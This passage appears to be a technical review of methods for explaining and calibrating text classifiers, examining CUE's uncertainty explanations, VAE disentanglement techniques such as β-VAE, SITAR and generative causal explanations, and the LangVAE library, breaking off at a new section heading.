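The KL term in this loss compares two predictions, whereas the one that defines a standard VAE compares the distribution of the latent vector with a fixed prior. No term in CUE's loss involves a prior. According to the supplement, this omission is deliberate. Li and colleagues tried a KL term towards the standard normal prior only in side experiments, both in place of the orthogonality term and alongside it. Training was unstable either way, and calibration was worse when the KL term replaced the orthogonality term. They suggest that such a prior may not suit a language model's representations.

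Without a prior, the encoder can improve the reconstruction by shrinking its noise to zero, which would make CUE an ordinary autoencoder. This does no harm in itself, since CUE doesn't need random samples, but it means that the latent value 0 has no special status, unlike in a standard VAE, where it is the centre of the prior.

### Calibration

A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives its label a probability of 0.8. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier departs from this. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin:

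ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin m) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Li and colleagues tested CUE on four datasets, using BERT and three related models with 11 to 125 million parameters. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. In MultiNLI, it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Emotion contains tweets with six possible labels, and GoEmotions contains Reddit comments with 27. The ECE without and with CUE was as follows.

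| Dataset | ALBERT | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.083 → 0.044 | 0.084 → 0.074 | 0.100 → 0.068 | 0.110 → 0.047 |
| GoEmotions | 0.045 → 0.040 | 0.057 → 0.021 | 0.054 → 0.033 | 0.060 → 0.032 |
| Emotion | 0.035 → 0.028 | 0.039 → 0.027 | 0.034 → 0.029 | 0.038 → 0.031 |
| MultiNLI | 0.047 → 0.034 | 0.038 → 0.023 | 0.032 → 0.026 | 0.037 → 0.026 |

CUE lowered the ECE in all 16 cases and changed the accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

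The paper compares CUE with three baselines. Label smoothing trains the classifier on slightly softened labels instead of all-or-nothing ones. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off and combines the answers. The third baseline puts a Bayesian layer, whose weights are random variables, in the same place as CUE.

In Li and colleagues' results, CUE has the lowest ECE in 12 of the 16 cases. This is a good record, but it contradicts their claim that CUE has the lowest ECE on every task with every model. On GoEmotions with ALBERT, Monte Carlo dropout (0.0345) and label smoothing (0.0353) both beat CUE (0.0395). Label smoothing also beat CUE on Emotion with ALBERT (0.0231 against 0.0282) and, very slightly, on MultiNLI with RoBERTa, and it tied with CUE on Emotion with BERT.

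The comparison is flawed because the figures without CUE are averages over five classifiers, while Li and colleagues instruct users of their code to choose one fine-tuned classifier and train five CUE modules on it. Part of a small gain could therefore come from the choice of classifier. For example, BERT's accuracy on CoLA rose from 0.800 to 0.812 with CUE, while the standard deviation between the plain BERT runs was 0.007. The choice of classifier can hardly explain the fall in ECE for RoBERTa on CoLA, which was more than three standard deviations.

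### Softer confidence

Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean that CUE distinguishes hard texts from easy ones. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.9, subtracting 0.1 from every confidence score brings its ECE to zero, even though every text still gets the same score.

CUE's loss comes close to asking for this kind of across-the-board reduction. Only the agreement and entropy terms involve the prediction, and a short calculation with a Lagrange multiplier gives the prediction that minimises the two together:

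ŷ′ₖ ∝ ŷₖ^(1/T), with T = 1 + γ₃/γ₂

where *k* runs over the labels. With γ₂ = γ₃, T is 2, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This is temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a classifier by choosing a single number T on held-out data. T is the same for every text, and no VAE is necessary. The other two terms and the limit of 100 dimensions pull CUE's real output away from this ideal, but the ideal itself contains nothing specific to a text beyond the original prediction. Temperature scaling wasn't among the baselines, so the experiments can't show that CUE improves on it.

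The average entropies are consistent with softening. In three of the 16 cases, the results table repeats numbers from another column where the entropy should be. CUE raised the entropy in all 13 of the others. The Bayesian layer usually lowered the entropy and raised the ECE relative to the plain classifier.

In one case CUE seems to have lowered the classifier's confidence too much. DistilBERT's average entropy on CoLA rose to 0.836, where the maximum for two labels appears to be 1. This means its average confidence was at most 0.73, but it was right 78% of the time, so it had become underconfident. Its ECE improved by only 0.01.

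The entropy term may not be what softens the predictions. When Li and colleagues removed the orthogonality term from CUE with BERT but kept the entropy term, average entropy on CoLA fell from 0.50 to 0.35, below plain BERT's 0.40. ECE was also worse than plain BERT's on all four datasets. They conclude that orthogonality helps the decoder produce uncertain representations. But the orthogonality term depends only on the decoder's weights and contains no information about which texts are hard, so a calibration gain that depends on it seems to come more from softening predictions in general than from identifying hard texts.

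(The same comparison seems to show a large loss in F1, a measure of classification quality, from 0.876 to 0.723 on CoLA. The sample output in the code gives 0.744 for the version with the orthogonality term, at the same accuracy, so the two printed values probably come from different versions of F1.)

Testing whether the classifier's wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than its right ones would help show whether CUE identifies likely errors or only softens predictions. With two labels, temperature scaling can't improve the result, because it leaves the ranking of texts by confidence unchanged. Xu and Fan (2026) ran such a test on medical images with *CUPID*, a later plug-in for frozen networks. On one dataset, a misclassified image had a higher epistemic score than a correctly classified one in about 86% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues report no comparable figure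 for CUE.

### From latent dimensions to words

CUE's more distinctive purpose is to trace uncertainty to particular words, which its simple decoder makes possible. Because the decoder is a matrix with no constant added, *e′* is a sum of 100 vectors, one for each latent dimension. With a more complicated decoder, the effect of one dimension would depend on the values of the others. For each text, the method works as follows.

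1. CUE computes the reconstruction difference, Δe = e′ − e.
2. It decodes each latent dimension separately, which gives the vector r_d = z_d w_d, the latent value times the decoder's direction for that dimension.
3. It scores each dimension by the inner product of r_d and Δe, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The score is high when r_d is long and points the same way as Δe.
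4. It adds up the vectors r_d of the highest-scoring dimensions.
5. It scores each token by the inner product of this sum and the token's own vector inside the language model. The highest-scoring tokens are the explanation.

The last step relies on a rough approximation of how a language model works. Li and colleagues treat the text representation as a weighted sum of the token vectors from the layer below, and assume that adjacent layers represent a text in similar ways. This omits the matrices that each layer applies to the token vectors. In BERT's upper layers, a token's vector also contains much information about the surrounding words, so a word can get a high score because of its neighbours.

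The latent dimensions are somewhat arbitrary too. Rotating all 100 decoder directions together, and the latent vectors to match, gives exactly the same *e′* for every text. If the encoder's noise is negligible, all four terms of the loss also stay the same, so training doesn't favor one set of dimensions over another. Unlike the directions in methods that edit a named concept, a dimension of CUE doesn't stand for a property such as negation or tense, and a second CUE module might divide the same information differently.

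### High scores without influence

The scores measure how far CUE moved the text representation, not how strongly the classification layer reacts to the move. For example, suppose the decoder's directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reconstruction difference is (2, 0.5). The inner products with the two directions are 2 and 0.5, so the first dimension ranks first. But if the classification layer has weights (0, 1), it ignores the first coordinate.

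Suppose the text representation moves from (1, −1) to (3, −0.5). The classifier's weighted sum goes from −1 to −0.5, and the probability of its label, "negative", falls from 0.73 to 0.62. Undoing only the change in the first dimension leaves the probability at 0.62, while undoing only the change in the second restores it to 0.73, so the second dimension caused the whole increase in uncertainty.

The published algorithm also multiplies each direction by its latent value, which makes the problem worse in this example. The scores become 3 × 2 = 6 and −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The second score is negative because that dimension's value moved towards zero. Shrinking a value towards zero is an obvious way to soften a prediction, so the scoring may rank the wrong dimensions at the bottom.

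For a linear classification layer, the correction is simply to multiply the change along each direction by the layer's weight for that direction. This gives 0 × 2 = 0 for the first dimension and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. Xu and Fan derive the general form, in which the change in a network's output is approximately its sensitivity times the deviation of its internal features. CUE's score includes the deviation but omits the sensitivity. CUPID is trained to change the features as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same, which would be contradictory if large changes always had large effects.

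Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate reduced the AUC of a toxicity classifier built on frozen embeddings from 85% to 50%, which is chance level. The noise looks small in each coordinate, but over 896 coordinates it adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length.

Li and colleagues do give an argument for relying on the size of the difference. They let U be the shift in the text representation that would make all K labels equally likely, and derive a limit on the change in entropy, ΔH:

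ΔH ≤ ‖Δe‖² × (log K − H) / ‖U‖²

From this upper limit they conclude that ΔH is proportional to ‖Δe‖², but the limit would also hold if ΔH were zero. The derivation treats Δe as a step along U, straight towards the point of greatest confusion. In the example, U is (0, 1), but most of Δe lies along the first axis, perpendicular to U. The classifier's weights enter the formula only through U, and the formula doesn't account for whether Δe points in that direction.

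The upper limit is also wrong, because the derivation treats entropy as convex when it is concave. If a classifier gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, moving its prediction halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.7 and 0.3, which increases entropy by 0.29 nats. The formula allows an increase of at most 0.18 nats.

The training loss is a better reason to trust the scores. A change like the 2 in the example increases the reconstruction loss without improving the entropy term, so a perfectly trained CUE wouldn't make it. It would make only those changes, among the ones its decoder can produce, that affect the classification layer's output. A real CUE will fall short of this because its encoder is noisy and because it is applied to texts it wasn't trained on. In a run with an additional prior term, Li and colleagues saw the reconstruction loss fluctuate throughout training. They don't measure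 how much of Δe is irrelevant to the classifier in the standard version. They could do so by comparing the ranking by CUE's scores with the ranking by weighted contributions, which requires only the weights of a layer they already have.

Another problem is that BERT's text representation has 768 numbers but CUE's bottleneck has only 100, so the reconstruction inevitably loses something. If the decoder's directions are perpendicular, as the training loss encourages, the part they can't represent is perpendicular to all of them and adds nothing to any dimension's score, but losing it can still change the prediction. CUE can't use a reconstruction baseline to separate these accidental losses from deliberate perturbation, because its reconstruction is the perturbation.

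### Removing dimensions

To test the scores, Li and colleagues ranked the 100 latent dimensions by score, divided them into ten groups, set the values in a group to zero and ran the classifier on the decoded result. They expected that removing the top dimensions would reduce the uncertainty, as it should if those dimensions cause it.

Instead, entropy rose on GoEmotions, Emotion and MultiNLI when the highest-scoring dimensions were missing, and so did ECE. Removing lower-ranked dimensions had less effect, and accuracy hardly changed whichever group was missing. Li and colleagues still conclude that the top dimensions contribute most to increasing uncertainty and reducing overconfidence. The rise in ECE fits the claim about overconfidence, but if these dimensions increased uncertainty, removing them should have lowered entropy.

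The result probably arises because setting a dimension to zero removes everything it carried about the text, including the evidence for the label, instead of just undoing CUE's change. In the two-dimensional example, CUE moved the second coordinate from −1 to −0.5. Returning it to −1 would make the classifier more confident, at 0.73. Setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction as CUE did, and the probability falls to 0.5. High-scoring dimensions tend to have large latent values, since the score multiplies by that value, so zeroing them removes more of the representation. A fairer test would reset each dimension to the value that reproduces the original text representation along that direction.

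There was no similar trend on CoLA. Li and colleagues suspect that a task with two labels is too simple to show one. Yet CUE improved calibration most on CoLA, where RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.047. Calibration can evidently improve a lot even when the scores don't identify the dimensions responsible.

The orthogonality term also matters here. When Li and colleagues trained CUE without it and repeated the test, ECE and entropy no longer followed a clear pattern, and accuracy fluctuated as they removed different dimensions. When the directions are perpendicular, the effects of removing two dimensions at least do not overlap in the text representation.

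### "Itchy trigger fingers"

The best evidence for the word-level explanations comes from an experiment on one Reddit comment. Its writer complains about being banned for answering a troll and adds that the moderators "have itchy trigger fingers". The correct label is disapproval, but BERT chose disappointment with a probability of 0.28, which CUE lowered to 0.19. CUE identified the idiom as a source of the uncertainty.

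Li and colleagues then edited the comment itself. Replacing the idiom with blank markers changed the label and made the classifier less uncertain. Rephrasing the idiom in more common words also made the classifier more confident, as we would expect if unfamiliar wording caused the uncertainty. The paraphrase is the more informative edit because it keeps the meaning and changes only the wording.

But Li and colleagues did this for only one comment, without a control. The idiom makes up three of the comment's 17 words, and masking three other words might also have changed the label. To test the method, one could mask the top-scoring words in every test comment, mask the same number of random words in a second copy, and compare the changes in entropy. The random masking would show how much entropy changes when any words are masked.

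The other published examples suggest possible causes of the classifier's errors. In a tweet about a "beloved" country, BERT's vocabulary splits "beloved" into three pieces, and the classifier misses the label "love". In a pair of sentences from MultiNLI, "unfulfilled" occurs in both, and the classifier wrongly decides that the second follows from the first. Developers could test whether the split word or the repeated word caused the error by running the classifier on a few edited sentences.

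The classifier got all nine examples wrong, and CUE lowered the probability of the wrong label in each, by between 0.02 and 0.20. This is desirable, but making every prediction less confident would do the same. The examples would be more convincing alongside some correct predictions, to show whether CUE leaves the confidence in those unchanged.

With ordinary texts, nobody knows the true source of a classifier's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues avoided this problem when testing CLUE by generating the data themselves. They trained a generative model on a real dataset, treated that model as the ground truth, and trained the classifier on artificial data drawn from it. Because they could calculate the true uncertainty of any input, they could check whether an explanation removed real ambiguity or exploited a quirk of the classifier. They also ran a study in which people used the explanations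 to predict which new inputs the classifier would be unsure about. A text version could start with something simpler, such as templates in which the experimenter chooses the word that makes the label ambiguous. The experimenter could then count how often CUE ranks that word first.

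## Separating latent factors that change a prediction from those that do not

CUE's latent dimensions don't stand for named properties, so even a correct ranking of them wouldn't identify the property that made the classifier unsure. The same problem arises when one latent dimension controls several properties. Suppose increasing a dimension turns "the soup was lovely" into "the engine was awful", and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative. Because the edit changed both topic and tone, it doesn't show which of them changed the label.

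In a disentangled latent space, each dimension, or group of dimensions, controls one factor of variation. If one dimension controlled topic and another controlled tone, a user could generate "the engine was lovely" and "the soup was awful" separately and see which changes the label.

### Penalties for dependence between dimensions

The best-known way to encourage disentanglement is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It multiplies the KL term of the standard VAE by a weight β, usually larger than 1. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, explain its effect by splitting the average KL term into two parts:

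average KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The first part, the mutual information I(x; z), measures how much the latent vector reveals about the input. Penalizing the second part pulls q(z), the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset, towards the prior, whose dimensions are independent. A larger β therefore discourages dependence between dimensions, but it also discourages the latent vector from carrying information about the input. That is a particular risk for text, where decoders already tend to ignore the latent vector.

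Factor-VAE leaves the standard KL term alone and adds a penalty on the total correlation:

TC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … )

The total correlation is zero when the dimensions are independent. For two Gaussian dimensions with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51 nats and a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.02. A related model, the β-TCVAE, divides the KL term into three parts and puts extra weight on the one that measures total correlation.

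Lang and colleagues combine the two penalties and replace the plain KL term with its distance from a target C, which lets the latent vector keep a chosen amount of information. They argue that a large β suits images, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but can discard useful information from tabular data.

### Why independence isn't enough

Independent dimensions need not correspond to topic and tone, because rotating the latent space can leave the output unchanged, as in CUE. Suppose z₁ controls tone, z₂ controls topic, and both are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Now define two new dimensions:

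u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The coordinates of u are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that converts u back to z before generating text would produce the same texts with the same probabilities. But increasing u₁ changes tone and topic together. The total correlation is zero in both versions, and no amount of unlabelled text can show which version has the meaningful dimensions.

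*Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) summarises a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that training without supervision can't in general guarantee that a model finds the disentangled factors. The model needs either supervision or an inductive bias, which is an assumption built into the model or the training method. A β-VAE may still find useful dimensions on a particular dataset if its design happens to favour them, but someone has to check whether it has.

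### Training the generator with the classifier

When the aim is to explain a classifier, the classifier's own output can provide the supervision. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a VAE while a finished classifier labels the data it generates. They divide the latent dimensions into two groups, α and β. (This β is unrelated to the weight in the β-VAE.) The α factors should change the classifier's output, and the β factors should account for everything else in the data. Training maximises

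I(α; Y) + λ × D

Y is the classifier's label, D measures how well the generated data match the real data, and λ balances the two terms. Without D, the generator could learn to produce inputs that change the label but never occur in practice.

The first term is an information flow, a measure of causal influence that Ay and Polani defined in 2008. It resembles mutual information, but it uses the probabilities of Y after someone sets α to a value, instead of the probabilities observed when α happens to have that value. The two can differ if something else affects both α and Y. Here nothing does, because the generator draws α independently of β, so the information flow equals the ordinary mutual information:

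I(α; Y) = H(Y) − average of H(Y | α)

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels half of the generated texts positive, so H(Y) is 0.69 nats. If α is tone, and fixing the tone makes one label 95% likely, the remaining entropy is 0.20 nats and the information flow is 0.49 nats. If α is topic, and fixing it makes one label only 55% likely, the information flow is 0.005 nats.

For the digit experiment below, each training step estimates this quantity as follows.

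1. Draw 100 values of α from the prior.
2. For each value, draw 25 values of β, decode the 25 combinations and run the classifier on the results.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities over the 25 results, which gives the distribution of Y for that α.
4. Compare the entropy of these distributions with the entropy of the overall average.

To choose the number of factors, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start with only β factors and add more until the generated data stop improving. They then turn β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ as needed to keep the data realistic, until the information flow levels off.

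In the simplest case, the classifier determines the choice of latent axes, which unlabelled data alone cannot do. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, a linear generator with one α factor, and Gaussian data that vary equally in every direction. In the best solution, α points in the direction that changes the classifier's output, and every β factor is perpendicular to that direction.

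With several α factors, the method separates what affects the classifier's prediction from what doesn't, but it may not separate the things that affect it from one another. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tried two α factors on a classifier that requires two conditions to hold at once. When λ was small, both factors pointed in the same direction, halfway between the two conditions. So if a text classifier relied on both topic and tone, one α factor could still mix them.

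Averaging over β can also hide a factor whose effect depends on another factor. Suppose α decides whether a review contains "good" or "bad", β decides whether "not" comes before the adjective, and "not" appears half the time. A classifier that handles negation perfectly will label half of the "good" texts and half of the "bad" texts positive. I(α; Y) is then zero, although changing the adjective reverses the label of every text. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a variant, I(α; Y | β), that holds β fixed and would give 0.69 nats here. Their main version could reach the same value if α included both the adjective and the negation, either as separate factors or combined in one.

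### Digits and clothing

The first image test used a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The VAE had one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, and the predicted label changed with them. Changing the β factors altered features such as the thickness and rotation of the strokes but did not change the label. A map of important pixels, such as LIME produces for images, can't make this distinction because the same pixels show both the loop and its thickness.

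The evidence for the digits consists of pictures. In another experiment, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier lost when each factor was removed. The classifier labels photographs of clothing as T-shirts, dresses or coats with 95.2% accuracy, and the VAE had two α factors and four β factors. To remove a factor, they encoded each image, replaced that factor's value with a random draw from the prior, decoded the result and ran the classifier on it. They also included a reconstruction baseline. They report in a chart that accuracy fell significantly when either α factor was removed and only negligibly when any one of the β factors was removed.

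The test measures whether a factor affects the label, so the fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the classifier made mistakes. If a new value of α turns a picture of a T-shirt into a picture of a dress, "dress" is the right answer, but the test still counts it as wrong.

The information flow from the α factors reached 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels, which leaves about 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the classifier's label. By a theorem that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite, the error rate of someone predicting the label from α alone would be at most half that number, or less than 5%. This applies to generated images, though, and the generator was trained to make the information flow large, so a high value mainly confirms that the training worked.

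During training, the decoder learns from the classifier's gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would alter the output, so it could learn faint patterns that trigger a label without changing anything a person would notice. The visible loops suggest that this didn't happen with the digits, but the value of I(α; Y) can't rule it out.

Separating α from β cleanly doesn't guarantee a good generator either. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues shrank the VAE for clothing from 64 filters per layer to 8, changing the first α factor still altered the label and changing the first β factor still didn't, but the generated clothes no longer looked much like the training images. Detecting this problem requires checking the accuracy on reconstructed images.

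### What would have to change for text

All these results come from images of 28 by 28 pixels. The method needs the gradient of the classifier's probabilities with respect to its input, so the classifier isn't strictly a black box. The gradient passes easily through the shades of grey that an image decoder outputs, but it can't pass through a text decoder's choice of words.

One solution is to decode into text representations, as CUE does, but then the user has no decoded examples to read. Another is to give the classifier a weighted mixture of word vectors at each position instead of a single word. But the classifier was never trained on such mixtures, so it may respond to them differently than it does to real sentences.

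The generator would also have to reproduce sentences much more faithfully than the VAEs in most of the experiments on text. Compute matters too, because the digit experiment ran the classifier 20 million times, on 2,500 generated images at each of 8,000 steps. That takes little compute with a small image network but a lot with a classifier built on a language model.

### Building the separation into a new classifier

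Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez avoid some of these difficulties by training the classifier as part of the VAE. They divide the latent dimensions into two groups in advance. The classifier uses only the first group, while the decoder uses both, so the second group can hold details that don't affect the label. In its best setting, their model labelled 98.2% of handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, it scored 71% to 74%, compared with 62% to 63% for an older semi-supervised VAE.

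The division prevents the classifier from using the second group, but the encoder can still store the digit's identity there too. Resampling that group could then turn a 3 into an 8. To check, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez replaced the second group with random values, decoded the images and classified them again. Their model kept its original labels more often than the older one. The most accurate version of their model was less reliable when the random values had a standard deviation well above the prior's value of 1. This matters little because the decoder rarely receives such values in training.

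For a 3, the resampled images suggested that the width of the upper and lower parts doesn't affect the prediction. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez made sure that the images they interpreted kept the original label, so those images illustrate changes that don't affect the prediction but can't reveal the model's failures. The method also explains only the classifier inside the VAE, so someone with an existing spam filter would have to replace that filter to use the method.

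### SITAR: adding noise to suspicious dimensions

SITAR (shortcut invariance via targeted anisotropic regularization) also trains a new classifier, but it gives the classifier every latent dimension and trains it to ignore some of them. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) designed it in *Shortcut Invariance* to keep classifiers from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. The β-VAE and the classifier train together, and each training step works as follows.

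1. The encoder maps a batch of images to latent vectors.
2. For each latent dimension j, SITAR calculates vⱼ, the absolute correlation between that dimension's mean and the label.
3. It adds random noise in proportion to the correlation: z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + s × vⱼ × eⱼ, where eⱼ is a standard normal draw and s sets the overall strength.
4. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy vector z̄.
5. A consistency term penalises the squared difference between the classifier's outputs for z and z̄.

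Pal and colleagues show that, for weak noise, the consistency term is approximately

s² × Σ vⱼ² × (sensitivity of the classifier to dimension j)²

A dimension whose correlation with the label is 0.72 gets a penalty 13 times as heavy as a dimension whose correlation is 0.20. The classifier can reduce the penalty by relying on dimensions that correlate less strongly.

The first test of SITAR used coloured digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can score at most about 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. A standard classifier learns to rely on colour and scores about 10% on the test images, while SITAR scored about 70%.

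In a β-VAE trained without labels, one dimension had a correlation of 0.72 with the label, and changing it altered the digit's colour while largely preserving its shape. When β was small, several dimensions encoded the colour, and SITAR did no better than a standard classifier. Adding equal noise to every dimension also failed, because it discouraged the use of shape as much as the use of colour. The method therefore needs disentangled dimensions and noise targeted at particular dimensions.

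The tests on photographs were harder because the training images contained no exceptions to the shortcut. For example, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of label and shortcut. Chroma-VAE is an earlier method that tries to confine the shortcut to one part of the latent space and then discards that part.

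| Task | Shortcut | Standard training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | gender | 27.5 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Attractiveness | smiling | 15.3 | 53.1 | 61.0 |
| Waterbird or landbird | background | 23.9 | 11.2 | 31.0 |

SITAR has the best score in every row, but guessing would give 50%. A score of 31% on the birds means the classifier still followed the background most of the time in the worst group. Chroma-VAE had higher average accuracy on all three tasks, including 70.5% against 57.1% on the birds.

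The noise for the birds was very weak, with s = 0.01 compared with 1 for the coloured digits. Since the penalty grows with the square of s, it was 10,000 times smaller for the same sensitivity. Pal and colleagues chose such settings by accuracy on validation images in which the background still matched the bird, so their choice didn't favour models that ignored the background.

Pal and colleagues also tested SITAR on microscope images of tumour tissue from hospitals that weren't in the training data. It scored 83.3%, and standard training scored 81.6%. They call the improvement significant, but the 1.7-point difference is smaller than SITAR's standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs.

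Their criticism of Chroma-VAE is relevant to every method that divides a latent space. Chroma-VAE's robustness largely disappeared when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. The dimensions meant to exclude the shortcut still contained it on a smaller scale. A nearest-neighbour classifier is barely affected by a coordinate that varies by only 0.01, but logistic regression can multiply that coordinate by 100. A dimension can therefore look inactive and still carry information that a classifier can use.

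The original version of the paper, from November 2025, lists its reliance on a β-VAE as a limitation and proposes pretrained encoders as future work. A later revision puts a small β-VAE on top of ResNet, a pretrained image network, and tests it on the faces, the birds and photographs of people performing six kinds of action. None of these tests uses text. The same design could work on BERT's text representations, where CUE also places its VAE, but someone would have to show that the shortcut ends up in a few latent dimensions.

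### Correlation with the label and use by the classifier

SITAR's correlations describe the data, but an explanation has to describe the classifier. The invented figures below are for two sentiment classifiers that act on the same latent space. The last two columns give the change in the probability of "negative" when one dimension increases and the others stay fixed.

| Dimension | Correlation with the label | Change in classifier A | Change in classifier B |
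|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the review | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Negative reviews in this dataset tend to be longer, so length correlates with the label, but only classifier B uses it. B's predictions also change with exclamation marks, which are uncorrelated with the label, possibly because of a few unusual training examples. The correlation column is the same for both classifiers because it is computed from only the encoder and the labels. Finding out what a classifier uses requires changing a dimension and running the classifier, which is how O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate the information flow.

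SITAR's success on the coloured digits depends on this distinction. Colour still predicts the label in the training data, but the classifier has learned to rely on it much less.

A feature can also correlate strongly with the label without being a shortcut. Pal and colleagues assume that simple shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than the features a classifier should use. The coloured digits satisfy this by design, because colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases (a correlation of 0.8) and shape in 75% (a correlation of 0.5). In most sentiment datasets, tone probably correlates with the label more strongly than any shortcut does, in which case SITAR would add the most noise to tone.

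### Checking disentanglement by traversal

Many scores for disentanglement require data whose true factors are known. Higgins and colleagues, for instance, hold one factor fixed while the others vary, and test whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the latent vectors. This is possible with computer-generated shapes but rarely with real reviews. Sentence VAEs have their own scores, which usually rely on labels for grammar or meaning.

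Lang and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need the true factors. It uses latent traversal, which moves one dimension through a series of values while keeping the others fixed.

1. Encode an input and choose evenly spaced values of one dimension around its mean.
2. Decode the latent vector at each value.
3. Calculate how much each feature of the output varies across the series.
4. Repeat for every dimension and input, and average the variances over the inputs.

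The result is a table with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each feature. Suppose traversing one dimension gives tone scores of 2, 4 and 6 while the topic score stays at 5. The row for that dimension contains the variances of the two scores, (4, 0), so the dimension controls tone alone.

Lang and colleagues summarise the table with a latent space separation index (LSSI) between 0 and 1. For each pair of rows, the main part of the index divides the sum of the absolute differences between their entries by the sum of all the entries in both rows. Two further factors lower the index, one when the dimensions affect few of the features and the other when a single dimension accounts for nearly all the variation. Both factors equal 1 in these invented examples, which have two dimensions and two features.

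| First dimension | Second dimension | LSSI |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |

Random starting values can change what a VAE's dimensions represent, so a table from a single trained VAE isn't reliable. Even when two runs find the same factors, tone may be dimension 1 in one and dimension 3 in the other. Lang and colleagues therefore train each model several times, usually ten, match the dimensions whose rows are most similar, and average the matched rows.

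Lang and colleagues tried this on five tabular datasets and two image datasets. On the two synthetic tabular datasets, whose factors were known, the LSSI ranked models much as two established scores did. This is encouraging, but they describe the index as a non-causal substitute for such scores, and they did not test it on text.

With text, the result would depend on which features someone chose to measure. If the features were individual words, even a perfect separation of topic and tone would score below 1, because a word like "delicious" depends on both. If they were ratings of topic, tone and length, the table would omit any property without a rating. The steps would also have to be large enough for the decoder to change some words.

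One could connect the table to a classifier by adding the classifier's probability as another column. If a dimension changed only tone and this probability, that would be good evidence that the classifier relies on tone. If the table showed that the dimension also changed topic, the user would have reason not to draw that conclusion.

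## Whether sentence latent spaces carry separable meanings: language-model VAEs

The clearest separation of latent factors so far came from small images. To explain a text classifier in the same way, a user needs a sentence latent space where a small move in a chosen direction makes a small change the user can name, such as a new subject or a different verb. Researchers in Manchester have tried to build such spaces on top of pretrained language models, with mixed results.

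### LangVAE and LangSpace

Optimus fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 together, which takes a lot of compute with larger models. *LangVAE and LangSpace* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library, LangVAE, that joins pretrained models without changing their weights.

1. A pretrained encoder computes a vector for each word of the sentence, and LangVAE pools these into one vector.
2. A small trainable layer converts that vector into a distribution over the latent vector *z*.
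3. A trainable matrix expands a draw of *z* into extra entries for the decoder's key–value cache.
4. The pretrained decoder writes the sentence word by word, using those entries as context.

Only the third step is new. For every word it has processed, a model like GPT-2 stores two vectors per layer: a key, which determines how much weight the word gets when the model processes later words, and a value, which is the information passed to those later words. LangVAE's extra entries have the same format, so they affect the decoder like words it has already processed. With 32 positions and GPT-2's 12 layers, the matrix turns 128 latent numbers into 384 key–value pairs, whereas Optimus's memory scheme gave each layer one vector.

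Any decoder with a standard cache will work, and only the connecting layers need training. For three decoders of 3 to 7 billion parameters, these layers were 2% to 8% of the size of the original models. But training converges more slowly, and the latent vector usually has to be larger than in Optimus.

The companion library, LangSpace, can traverse one latent dimension at a time, interpolate between two sentences, add and subtract latent vectors, calculate disentanglement scores and plot clusters. Its traversal probe returns a table with the original sentence, the dimension, the distance moved and the new sentence. A user could run a classifier on the new sentences.

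### Twenty-four combinations

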